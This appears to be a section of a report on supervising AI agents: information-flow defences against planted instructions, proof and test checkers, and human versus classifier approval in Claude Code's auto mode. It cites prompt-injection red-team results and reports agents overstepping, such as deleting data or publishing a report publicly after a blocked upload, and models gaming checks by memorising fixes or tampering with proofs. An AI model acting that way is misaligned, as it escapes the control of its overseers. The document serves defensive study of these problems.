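Some of these tasks become possible if the planner receives only a little information from the data. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planner can have the isolated model answer only yes or no. Although the answer comes from untrusted text, it is too short to carry an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. If the answer is yes, the isolated model puts the date, time and participants into a fixed form, and the planner passes the form to the calendar without reading it. A false email could still cause the agent to create an unwanted meeting, but not to transfer money.

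The same method works for a choice from a short list, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply. It doesn't help if the possible actions aren't known in advance. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of the version they tested because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so the table does not show how many tasks it might recover.

AgentDojo may also understate the problem. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on new tasks meant to represent the changing situations that earlier tests neglected. Under attack, an undefended agent using GPT-4o completed about half the tasks in each set. Most defended agents still completed more than half of the AgentDojo tasks, but on the new tasks every defended agent that used GPT-4o fell well below the undefended one, and most blocked too much. The best result, 53.4 per cent, came from a model trained to resist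 planted instructions. Since that defence relies on training instead of rules, the comparison is only indirect evidence about systems like FIDES.

### Planning around the rules

FIDES enforces rules that its planner isn't given. The planner may unnecessarily reveal hidden text, causing the program to block its next three calls. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES to prevent this. Each tool's description includes its policy, and the agent tracks whether its context is still trusted. Before revealing hidden text, it must give a reason and list the calls it plans to make next. The enforcement program is unchanged, so a bad plan can waste time, require extra approvals or leave the task unfinished, but it can't weaken the rules.

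PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a document, that is, to declare its contents trusted. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and a person has to approve all ten actions. If the person reads the email first and endorses it, the agent can complete the list after asking the person once.

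The agent doesn't always need to ask for approval. In one run, the user wanted a summary of a day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The agent planned to show the user this information and take no consequential action, so it revealed the text without endorsement and finished without approval.

The table compares the two designs on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. An endorsement counts as one approval in the approval load.

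| Model | Agent | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Approval load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 50.3% | 56.3% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | PRUDENTIA | 42.5% | 61.4% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 50.1% | 64.3% | 18.8 |
| o3-mini | PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | 69.8% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 53.2% | 75.7% | 36.8 |
| o4-mini | PRUDENTIA | 59.4% | 73.2% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
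| GPT-5 | PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Kolluri and colleagues mainly claim that PRUDENTIA completes up to 9 per cent more tasks without approvals and cuts the approval load by up to 1.9 times, based on results with o3-mini and o4-mini. With GPT-5, it completed almost 16 percentage points more tasks without approvals and had less than a fifth of the approval load. With GPT-4o, it completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES and had three times the approval load. A designer should therefore test this kind of planning with the model that will run the agent.

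The researchers also used WASP, a test in which an agent operates simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit where some pages contain planted instructions. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals. The basic agent needed between 1 and 3.7 per task on average, and planted instructions diverted it in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the website. PRUDENTIA completed more tasks in seven of eight comparisons and the same number in the other, because the planted text no longer distracted the planner. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which don't require the agent to read untrusted text. FIDES did about as well, so WASP is evidence for hiding untrusted text from the planner, but not for planning around the rules.

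PRUDENTIA needs more computing than either simpler design. With GPT-4o, an average task cost between 3.9 and 6.3 US cents, 4 to 10 times as much as with a basic agent under the same rules, and took about twice as many turns. If a person's time costs $60 an hour, a one-minute approval costs a dollar, so saving one approval in every 20 tasks would cover the extra 3 to 5 cents per task. The researchers had not tried to reduce the computing cost.

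One endorsement can also be harder for a person than one approval, because the reader has to notice a harmful line anywhere in a document, whereas someone who approves a bank transfer sees the amount and the recipient. A reader who misses the line has approved everything the agent does because of it. In the to-do example, the person has one chance to notice a bad item instead of ten, although approval fatigue may make the later chances of little use. Kolluri and colleagues did not test people. They suggest that the request show where the data came from and how the program has labelled it, since attackers can't alter the labels.

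### How much a better layout can recover

When several agents share a task, they pass on labels with their messages. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of the resulting loss a designer can avoid by arranging the agents differently. The researchers simulated tasks of up to 20 tool calls without a language model. Some calls returned sensitive data, and any agent that received such data kept the sensitive label from then on. The researchers measured the loss as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive data or ran under a sensitive label.

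They found three ways to reduce it:

- **Let agents communicate directly.** An agent that only relays a message still picks up its label. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending messages through a central coordinator made the loss about 5 percentage points higher than in the ideal layout.
- **Use more agents.** Each agent's separate context keeps some labels from spreading.
- **Give the sensitive tools to a few agents.** For instance, one agent might handle all the banking data.

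Direct links between agents also add monitoring work. If every agent can write to every other, 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Random networks with about 30 per cent of the possible links performed nearly as well as fully connected ones.

Even the ideal layout, which links exactly those agents that need one another's results, loses a good deal. If 4 of a task's 20 calls return sensitive data, those calls alone cause a 20 per cent loss, and every call that uses their results adds to it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design can reduce label creep but can't prevent it.

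The simulation may overestimate the loss in real systems. The measure counts all calls under a sensitive label as losses, although the permitted-flow policy would allow many of them. The simulated agents also lack the placeholders that protect the planner in FIDES from untrusted text. Gregory and colleagues plan to repeat the measurements with real agents.

For going beyond the limit, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends declassification, a controlled release of specified sensitive information. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left it out of PRUDENTIA. They argue that whether a secret may leave depends heavily on the situation, so a person should approve each message instead of clearing the data for every later use.

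*GIF* (2026) describes a system designed to avoid asking a person. It estimates how strongly each labelled word influenced the agent's proposed action, and a language model then decides whether to allow the action. This could allow many harmless actions that stricter labels would block, but the final decision again rests with a model that can make mistakes.

### When the labels or policies are wrong

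Microsoft now offers FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Developers who use it still need correct labels and policies, which are harder to get right outside a test. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targeted it, but developers have no such list of attacks. They assumed that only an email's sender and recipients were allowed to read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. Willison worries about asking ordinary users to write security policies, because he finds it difficult himself after two decades of work on application security.

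A label or policy that is too strict causes refused calls and approval requests during routine work. In one messaging task, FIDES fetched a list of channels it didn't need. The list was untrusted, and revealing it blocked the rest of the task. A developer can find such problems by recording which data caused each refusal. If most refusals trace back to a source that outsiders can't write to, the label on that source is probably wrong.

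When a label or policy is too loose, the program allows the harmful call and records nothing unusual. For instance, if a system marks a document as trusted after a classifier finds nothing suspicious in it, the guarantee is only as good as the classifier. Before deployment, a developer can place harmless test instructions in every outside source and check whether any of them leads to a consequential action.

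A benchmark sometimes counts an attack as successful even though the security policy allows the resulting action. In AgentDojo, several attacks on the protected agents counted as successes because a planted instruction had led to a Slack message. The messages contained no links and revealed nothing confidential, so the policy allowed them. A company that doesn't want outsiders to influence its internal messages at all would need a stricter policy.

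An agent can make a bad decision even when its data is labelled correctly and it follows every policy. One AgentDojo banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates, which were trusted, and hid the descriptions, which were not. The planner judged a large payment suspicious without seeing its description and changed the password. This broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted the task as completed, but the same reasoning would treat an ordinary rent payment as fraud. Kolluri and colleagues therefore claim only that information-flow control can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, not as a check on the model's own mistakes.

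## Checking the result instead of the steps

Checking a learned component's finished output can catch mistakes that information-flow rules miss. The component can propose any result, but the result takes effect only after a checker accepts it. Sha's verified check on an unverified sorting program works this way.

A supervisor that checks only the result can reduce capability very little, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,633 by trying each prime number in turn takes 24 trials, but confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. The component may also use methods that nobody could certify, because the supervisor doesn't restrict its steps. If an attempt fails, the system can try again.

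Call a checker sound if it never accepts a wrong result, and suppose for now that it also accepts every right one. If each attempt is right with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a component is right 10 per cent of the time, the probability that it is right at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. It needs ten attempts on average to produce a correct result. If an attempt costs g, a check costs c, and each attempt is right with probability p, a correct result costs (g + c) / p on average. With attempts at $2 and checks at 10 cents, that is $21. If each check takes an expert an hour at $100, it is $1,020.

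The 88 per cent figure depends on how independent the attempts are and how good the checker is. Throughout the table, the component is right in 10 per cent of attempts on average, and it stops at the first accepted result or after 20 attempts.

| Situation | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound checker, every task equally hard | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Sound checker, half the tasks at 20% and half impossible for the component | 49% | 0% | 51% |
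| Checker refuses half of all correct attempts, at random | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| Checker refuses every correct attempt on half of the tasks | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| Checker accepts 5% of wrong attempts | 66% | 30% | 4% |

Repetition makes up for random refusals but not for systematic ones. It also gives an unsound checker more chances to accept a wrong result, as happened with Wan and colleagues' gate.

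Failed attempts must also do no harm, so the designer still has to limit what the component can touch.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics comes closest to the ideal case. A proof assistant is a program in which people or models write theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Lean is the most widely used proof assistant in this work.

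Google DeepMind's AlphaProof drew wide attention to the combination of a learned prover and Lean in July 2024. A language model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into formal statements. AlphaProof then learned by trying to prove or disprove them, and Lean checked its attempts in place of human graders. Translation errors did little harm in training, because AlphaProof could still practise on a misstated problem. They would have mattered at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, so experts translated the six problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth, which together earned a silver-medal score. Some solutions took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

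By 2026 the proposers were working on research problems. On 6 October, OpenAI announced results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9 per cent of them. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether more attempts would help, so the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too.

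OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain errors. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, some of them to repair proofs. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4 per cent of the release. That is a minimum for the share needing withdrawal or revision, since mathematicians had barely begun to read the release.

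About 42 per cent of the main results in the release have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A strict rule of publishing only those would have held back the other 58 per cent or so. Sutherland expects errors in some of the proofs, possibly serious ones, but expects most to turn out correct or repairable. If he is right, most of what the rule held back would have been good work. Alex Townsend of Cornell, quoted in Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Much of the remaining work would then have been delayed rather than lost.

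Human checking is slower. First Proof, an experiment in early 2026, tested AI systems on research problems. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning several solutions that had at first looked credible, and that they would need days to vet the submissions properly.

### What is left for people to judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a translator wrote "odd numbers" instead of "primes", a model could prove the result in one line (every such number is 1 plus an odd number), and Lean would correctly accept it. A model optimized to produce accepted proofs may find such gaps more readily than a person would. It might also add an axiom that assumes the conclusion, or use Lean's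 programming features to interfere with the check.

People can check a statement much faster than a proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* covers ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August. It describes a file that lists twelve main results, with the axioms behind each and the location of its formal version. To check the translation into Lean, a reader can read those twelve statements and any unfamiliar definitions they use, instead of 249 pages. An independent kernel can recheck the proofs.

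Checking a Lean proof does not check the written argument it was translated from. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, the chatbot produced a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled would have concluded that the original argument was sound.

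They found the same kind of mismatch in OpenAI's most prominent result. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, and published a paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. For another bound, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different argument. These mismatches arise because the model revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and no step compares that proof with the written one.

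Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters to a mathematician who uses the four-derivative lemma in other work, because the machine check doesn't cover that lemma, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down.

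Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation of mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their proof concerns the worst possible texts, in which resolving an ambiguity may require the answer to an unsolvable problem. It doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary papers, and two examples from one proof are too few to establish that.

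A proof assistant also can't show whether a theorem is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one of those had a Lean check.

### Software tests as checkers

Programmers have long used tests in the same way. A developer or an agent proposes a change, and the project accepts it only if the tests pass. But a test checks only particular inputs, while a proof covers all of them. Suppose an agent must repair a function that sorts lists, and the tests try five lists. A program that only stores the five correct answers will pass. Having a person test the agent's code helps only partly, because people still miss some defects.

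Tests can also reject good work. For years, developers of language models compared coding ability using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, one group of tests must pass to show that an edit solves the issue, and another must still pass to show that it has broken nothing else. OpenAI prepared this set in 2024 partly because the tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and rejected correct solutions.

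Some tests were still faulty after the repair. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, describes an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left about 95 problems unsolved, so faulty tests may explain much of what looked like a limit on the models.

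Some of these tests required specific implementation details, and others checked functions that the task never described. A model can pass such a test by luck or by remembering the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reports that three leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. On those problems, a model that had seen the answer had an advantage over one that solved the bug in its own way.

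OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, a review found flaws in about 30 per cent of its tasks, because those taken from real projects can be too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

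These figures come from benchmarks, and a company's own test suite may be better or worse. A developer can run the suite on several correct solutions by different programmers to see how often it rejects good work, and on code with deliberate faults to see how often it accepts bad work. The agent should not be able to edit the tests. If the agent keeps failing the same test, someone should read the test before paying for more attempts, since it may reject every correct solution.

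### When no checker exists

In open-ended research, even a person may struggle to say in advance what a correct result would look like. A program can confirm that the code runs and that the numbers match the tables, but deciding whether the experiment answers the question takes judgement.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers prepared for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly. Two papers are too few for a success rate, and authors may be harsh on an unfamiliar approach to their own question. Still, the agents fell short in the part of the work that no program could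 score.

Repeated attempts are a poor remedy when a person must assess each one. If one attempt in ten were acceptable and an author needed a day to assess each, a good result would take ten days of the author's time on average, perhaps more than doing the work directly. The author may also accept a persuasive but wrong paper, and each further attempt adds another chance of this. Designers often replace the author with a score that a program can compute, but the score can have the same faults as a bad test.

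Even in mathematics, some results wait for human judgement. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct.

### The cost of making work easy to check

Where no formal checker is available, a developer can train a model to write work that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model solved school arithmetic problems, and a much smaller model judged its solutions. In each round of training, the researchers taught the small model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then rewarded the large model for solutions that the small model found convincing. The large model had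 to write correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its other role, and the small model learned from the wrong ones what to look out for.

Over the rounds, the small model became harder to fool. People with limited time, who had played no part in the training, also became better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at spotting errors in the deliberately misleading ones.

The helpful model gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. For example, if training for correctness alone raised accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent, the helpful model would reach only 70. But training for correctness alone made solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. Which model is more useful depends on whether anyone will check the answers. If the checker is always right, a model that is right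 70 per cent of the time reaches 91 per cent in two independent attempts, compared with 80 per cent for the unchecked model. The gain will be smaller if the checker is a small model or a hurried reader, because both make mistakes.

Those experiments used easy problems and models that are now old. In the Navier–Stokes work, OpenAI made the result checkable after the model had found a solution, so the model did not have to search for an answer in a form that was easy to check. By the company's account in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalisation and verification took another 17, adding about a fifth to the time. This is one result, and OpenAI chose to publicise it. The company has not yet produced Lean versions of more than half of the main results in its October release.

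The extra 17 hours produced a proof that a computer can check but people cannot easily read. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page paper is technically correct but have learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said it was "not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases, and a person edited one of the October papers, on the Riemann zeta function, to make it readable.

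## Approving an agent's actions, by a person or an automated reviewer

Checking an agent's work after it finishes is too late if the agent can do damage along the way. For example, a coding agent might delete a customer database while fixing a bug, before anyone tests the fix. Many agents therefore ask the user for permission before taking a consequential action.

In manual mode, when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code proposes a command, the program shows the command to the user and waits. The user can approve it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind. A person can allow more than a fixed rule could, because they can take the task into account, while the rule has to treat the same command the same way every time. But this only works if the user reads the prompts.

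### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one action in a thousand is harmful, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the harmful ones will approve 99.9 per cent of actions. The way people configure the program is stronger evidence of carelessness. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had switched them off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules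 were broad enough to allow almost any command.

Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 per cent of single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. They may, but a plan also covers many actions, and a user may reject it because of any one of them. If someone objects to 3 per cent of actions, and the objections are independent, they will object to something in about 39 per cent of plans that contain 16 actions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). Even if people look no harder at plans, approving a plan takes one decision instead of 16.

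Approval prompts often give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that the user's review played a part in 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script does. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. They also described agents doing more than they had asked within the workspace they had allowed. Limiting an agent's permission to a workspace does not prevent this.

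Designers can reduce the number of approval prompts, but the common methods have drawbacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that rules that always allow a command silently widen what the agent may do, and that a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can act without asking, limits damage only if someone has configured it correctly. Anthropic adds that each new capability needs its own configuration, and that tasks which need the network break the isolation. Another option is to have a program screen actions by risk and interrupt the person only rarely, as Anthropic's auto mode does.

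### What people and a classifier catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how many dangerous commands people catch. The testers did coding work in a test environment, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if approved.

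The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier in auto mode, a language model that judges proposed actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's counts give the full breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

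People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, so people added almost nothing as a second check, at least on commands like these.

The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Turan's simulation, in which the reviewer caught everything in the first 25 requests, was therefore far too optimistic. Because the testers missed most dangerous commands even near the start, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Many testers probably already had a habit of approving requests.

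The testers in this experiment had no code of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Each tester saw one planted command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve from the start. The commands were clearly dangerous from their text, which makes them the easiest kind for a classifier that reads text to catch. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that did better in it.

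We can use these results in the test for whether a check is worth its cost. In the earlier example, one action in a thousand was harmful and each harmful action would cost $10,000. The expected harm is therefore $10 per action, and a check prevents that amount multiplied by its catch rate.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Harm prevented per action |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 89% | $8.90 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | $1.36 |
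| Tester after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | about $0.50 |

If a review takes 50 cents of someone's time, the average tester prevents nearly three times that much harm, not counting the cost of false blocks. The tired tester only breaks even. Having a person also review everything after the classifier would prevent only about 6 cents of further harm for each 50-cent review.

The classifier costs much less per action. In March, Anthropic measured its false-block rate at 0.4 per cent, which comes to 8 cents per action if each false block costs $20. Ignoring computing costs, the classifier would pay for itself even if only one action in about 110,000 were harmful, whereas the tired tester's review would pay for itself only if at least one in 1,000 were.

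### How the automated reviewer works

Auto mode combines fixed rules with a classifier. Anthropic describes the following steps for each proposed action:

1. **Rules.** The program allows tools that only read or search, along with actions that match the user's narrow rules. It sets aside broad rules that would let the agent run any code.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The program allows these without consulting the classifier, because developers can review them later in the project's record of changes.
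3. **A quick judgement.** Everything else goes to the classifier, which gives a single yes-or-no answer and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. **A slower judgement.** If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same information again with step-by-step reasoning. Its second answer is final.
5. **Refusal.** The agent receives the reason for a refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task.

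After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the program stops the agent and returns control to the person. If nobody is present, it ends the session.

By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command personally, and companies can add their own refusals. In an example from Anthropic's staff, uploading a report to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode refused and asked the user what to do.

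The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the classifier. But the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found it in a list or invented it.

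Anthropic tested the two judgements on 10,000 real actions by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both judgements | 0.4% | 17% |

The slower judgement greatly reduces false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. With the figures from the earlier example, the extra misses cost $1.04 per action, so the slower judgement is worth having only if a false block costs more than about $13. Anthropic reports that a false block usually leads to one retry, which costs much less than that. But with the quick judgement alone, a session would on average reach 20 false blocks after about 235 harmless actions, and the program would hand the work back to the person. The cost of false blocks would then include the interruptions that auto mode is supposed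 to prevent.

The 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic examined the misses and found that in most of them the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried made the classifier worse overall.

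The limit of three refusals in a row restricts the repeated attempts that Wan and colleagues warned about. If errors were independent and the miss rate were 11 per cent, as in the tester study, the chance of at least one dangerous attempt getting through would be 30 per cent for three attempts and 69 per cent for ten. Real errors are probably not independent, because the classifier receives the earlier attempts along with the new one, but the limit helps either way.

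### Results from daily use

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Anthropic supported the change with customer data as well as the tester study.

One comparison used real sessions from May and June that the company's safety systems had already flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, which the user had not explicitly requested, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

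These are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If, for example, the safety systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, the overall rates of serious harm would be 0.063 and 0.072 per cent, slightly worse for auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have done different work. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to grade a random sample of all sessions in each mode.

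The company also reports that users of auto mode in its business plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, which are changes submitted for inclusion in a project. This may be because better developers, or those with more routine work, adopted it earlier. The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of their value. Garner Health, a customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so comparing its output before and after would at least avoid self-selection. At another customer, Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included a refusal, but estimating how much useful work the refusals prevented would require knowing how many were correct.

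Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught.

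Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios in which planted text tried to redirect the agent, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time even with every permission check switched off. The test is more informative about the automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time without the reviewer and 5.83 per cent with it. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available in July, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

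Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but points out that it still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation, and prefers to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

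### Independent tests

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues tested auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, using 128 scenarios in which the request left it unclear what the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions it should have blocked, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Many of the risky actions were file edits, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier. The scenarios also focused on consent, which Anthropic had found to be the classifier's main weakness. The 81 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, and Anthropic has since changed the system, but the result does show that auto mode is a poor substitute for clear instructions.

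In October, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) published a broader test, *Shall We Approve?* They ran coding agents on 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, in which the obvious way to fulfil an ordinary request causes harm, such as leaking a password. They also built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run does hidden damage to a file, and compared their own system, Caper, with auto mode and several other reviewers. In the table, a safely completed task is one that the agent finished without causing harm.

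| Supervisor | SABER: harmed | SABER: safely completed | Hidden damage: harmed | Hidden damage: safely completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 40.2% |
| Caper in the researchers' program | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

Auto mode prevented about a quarter of the harm on SABER, but the share of tasks that agents completed safely fell by 13 percentage points. The reviewer accounts for only part of that loss, because the unsupervised agent ran in the researchers' own program while auto mode ran in Claude Code. The researchers also used an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier and ran each task only once.

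Comparisons within one program are fairer. In the researchers' program, Caper reduced the share of harmed tasks by 13.0 percentage points and the share of safely completed tasks by 8.8. On these tasks, it is worth using if the average harm is more than about two thirds as bad as a completed task is good. Inside Claude Code, with the same agent and the same model as judge, Caper led to less harm than auto mode and slightly more completed tasks.

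The difference lies in the evidence the reviewer receives. Most reviewers read the text of a command, but the same text can have different effects. Depending on a settings file, a command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another. Wu and colleagues gave each of their 102 dangerous tasks a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. One text-based reviewer blocked the command in 8.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks and the same share of the safe twins, as Wan and colleagues' inequality predicts when the evidence is identical.

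Caper obtains better evidence by running the command first:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's environment, which has no network connection.
2. It runs the command there and holds back the output.
3. It writes a short report of what happened, such as files changed, passwords read and connections attempted.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

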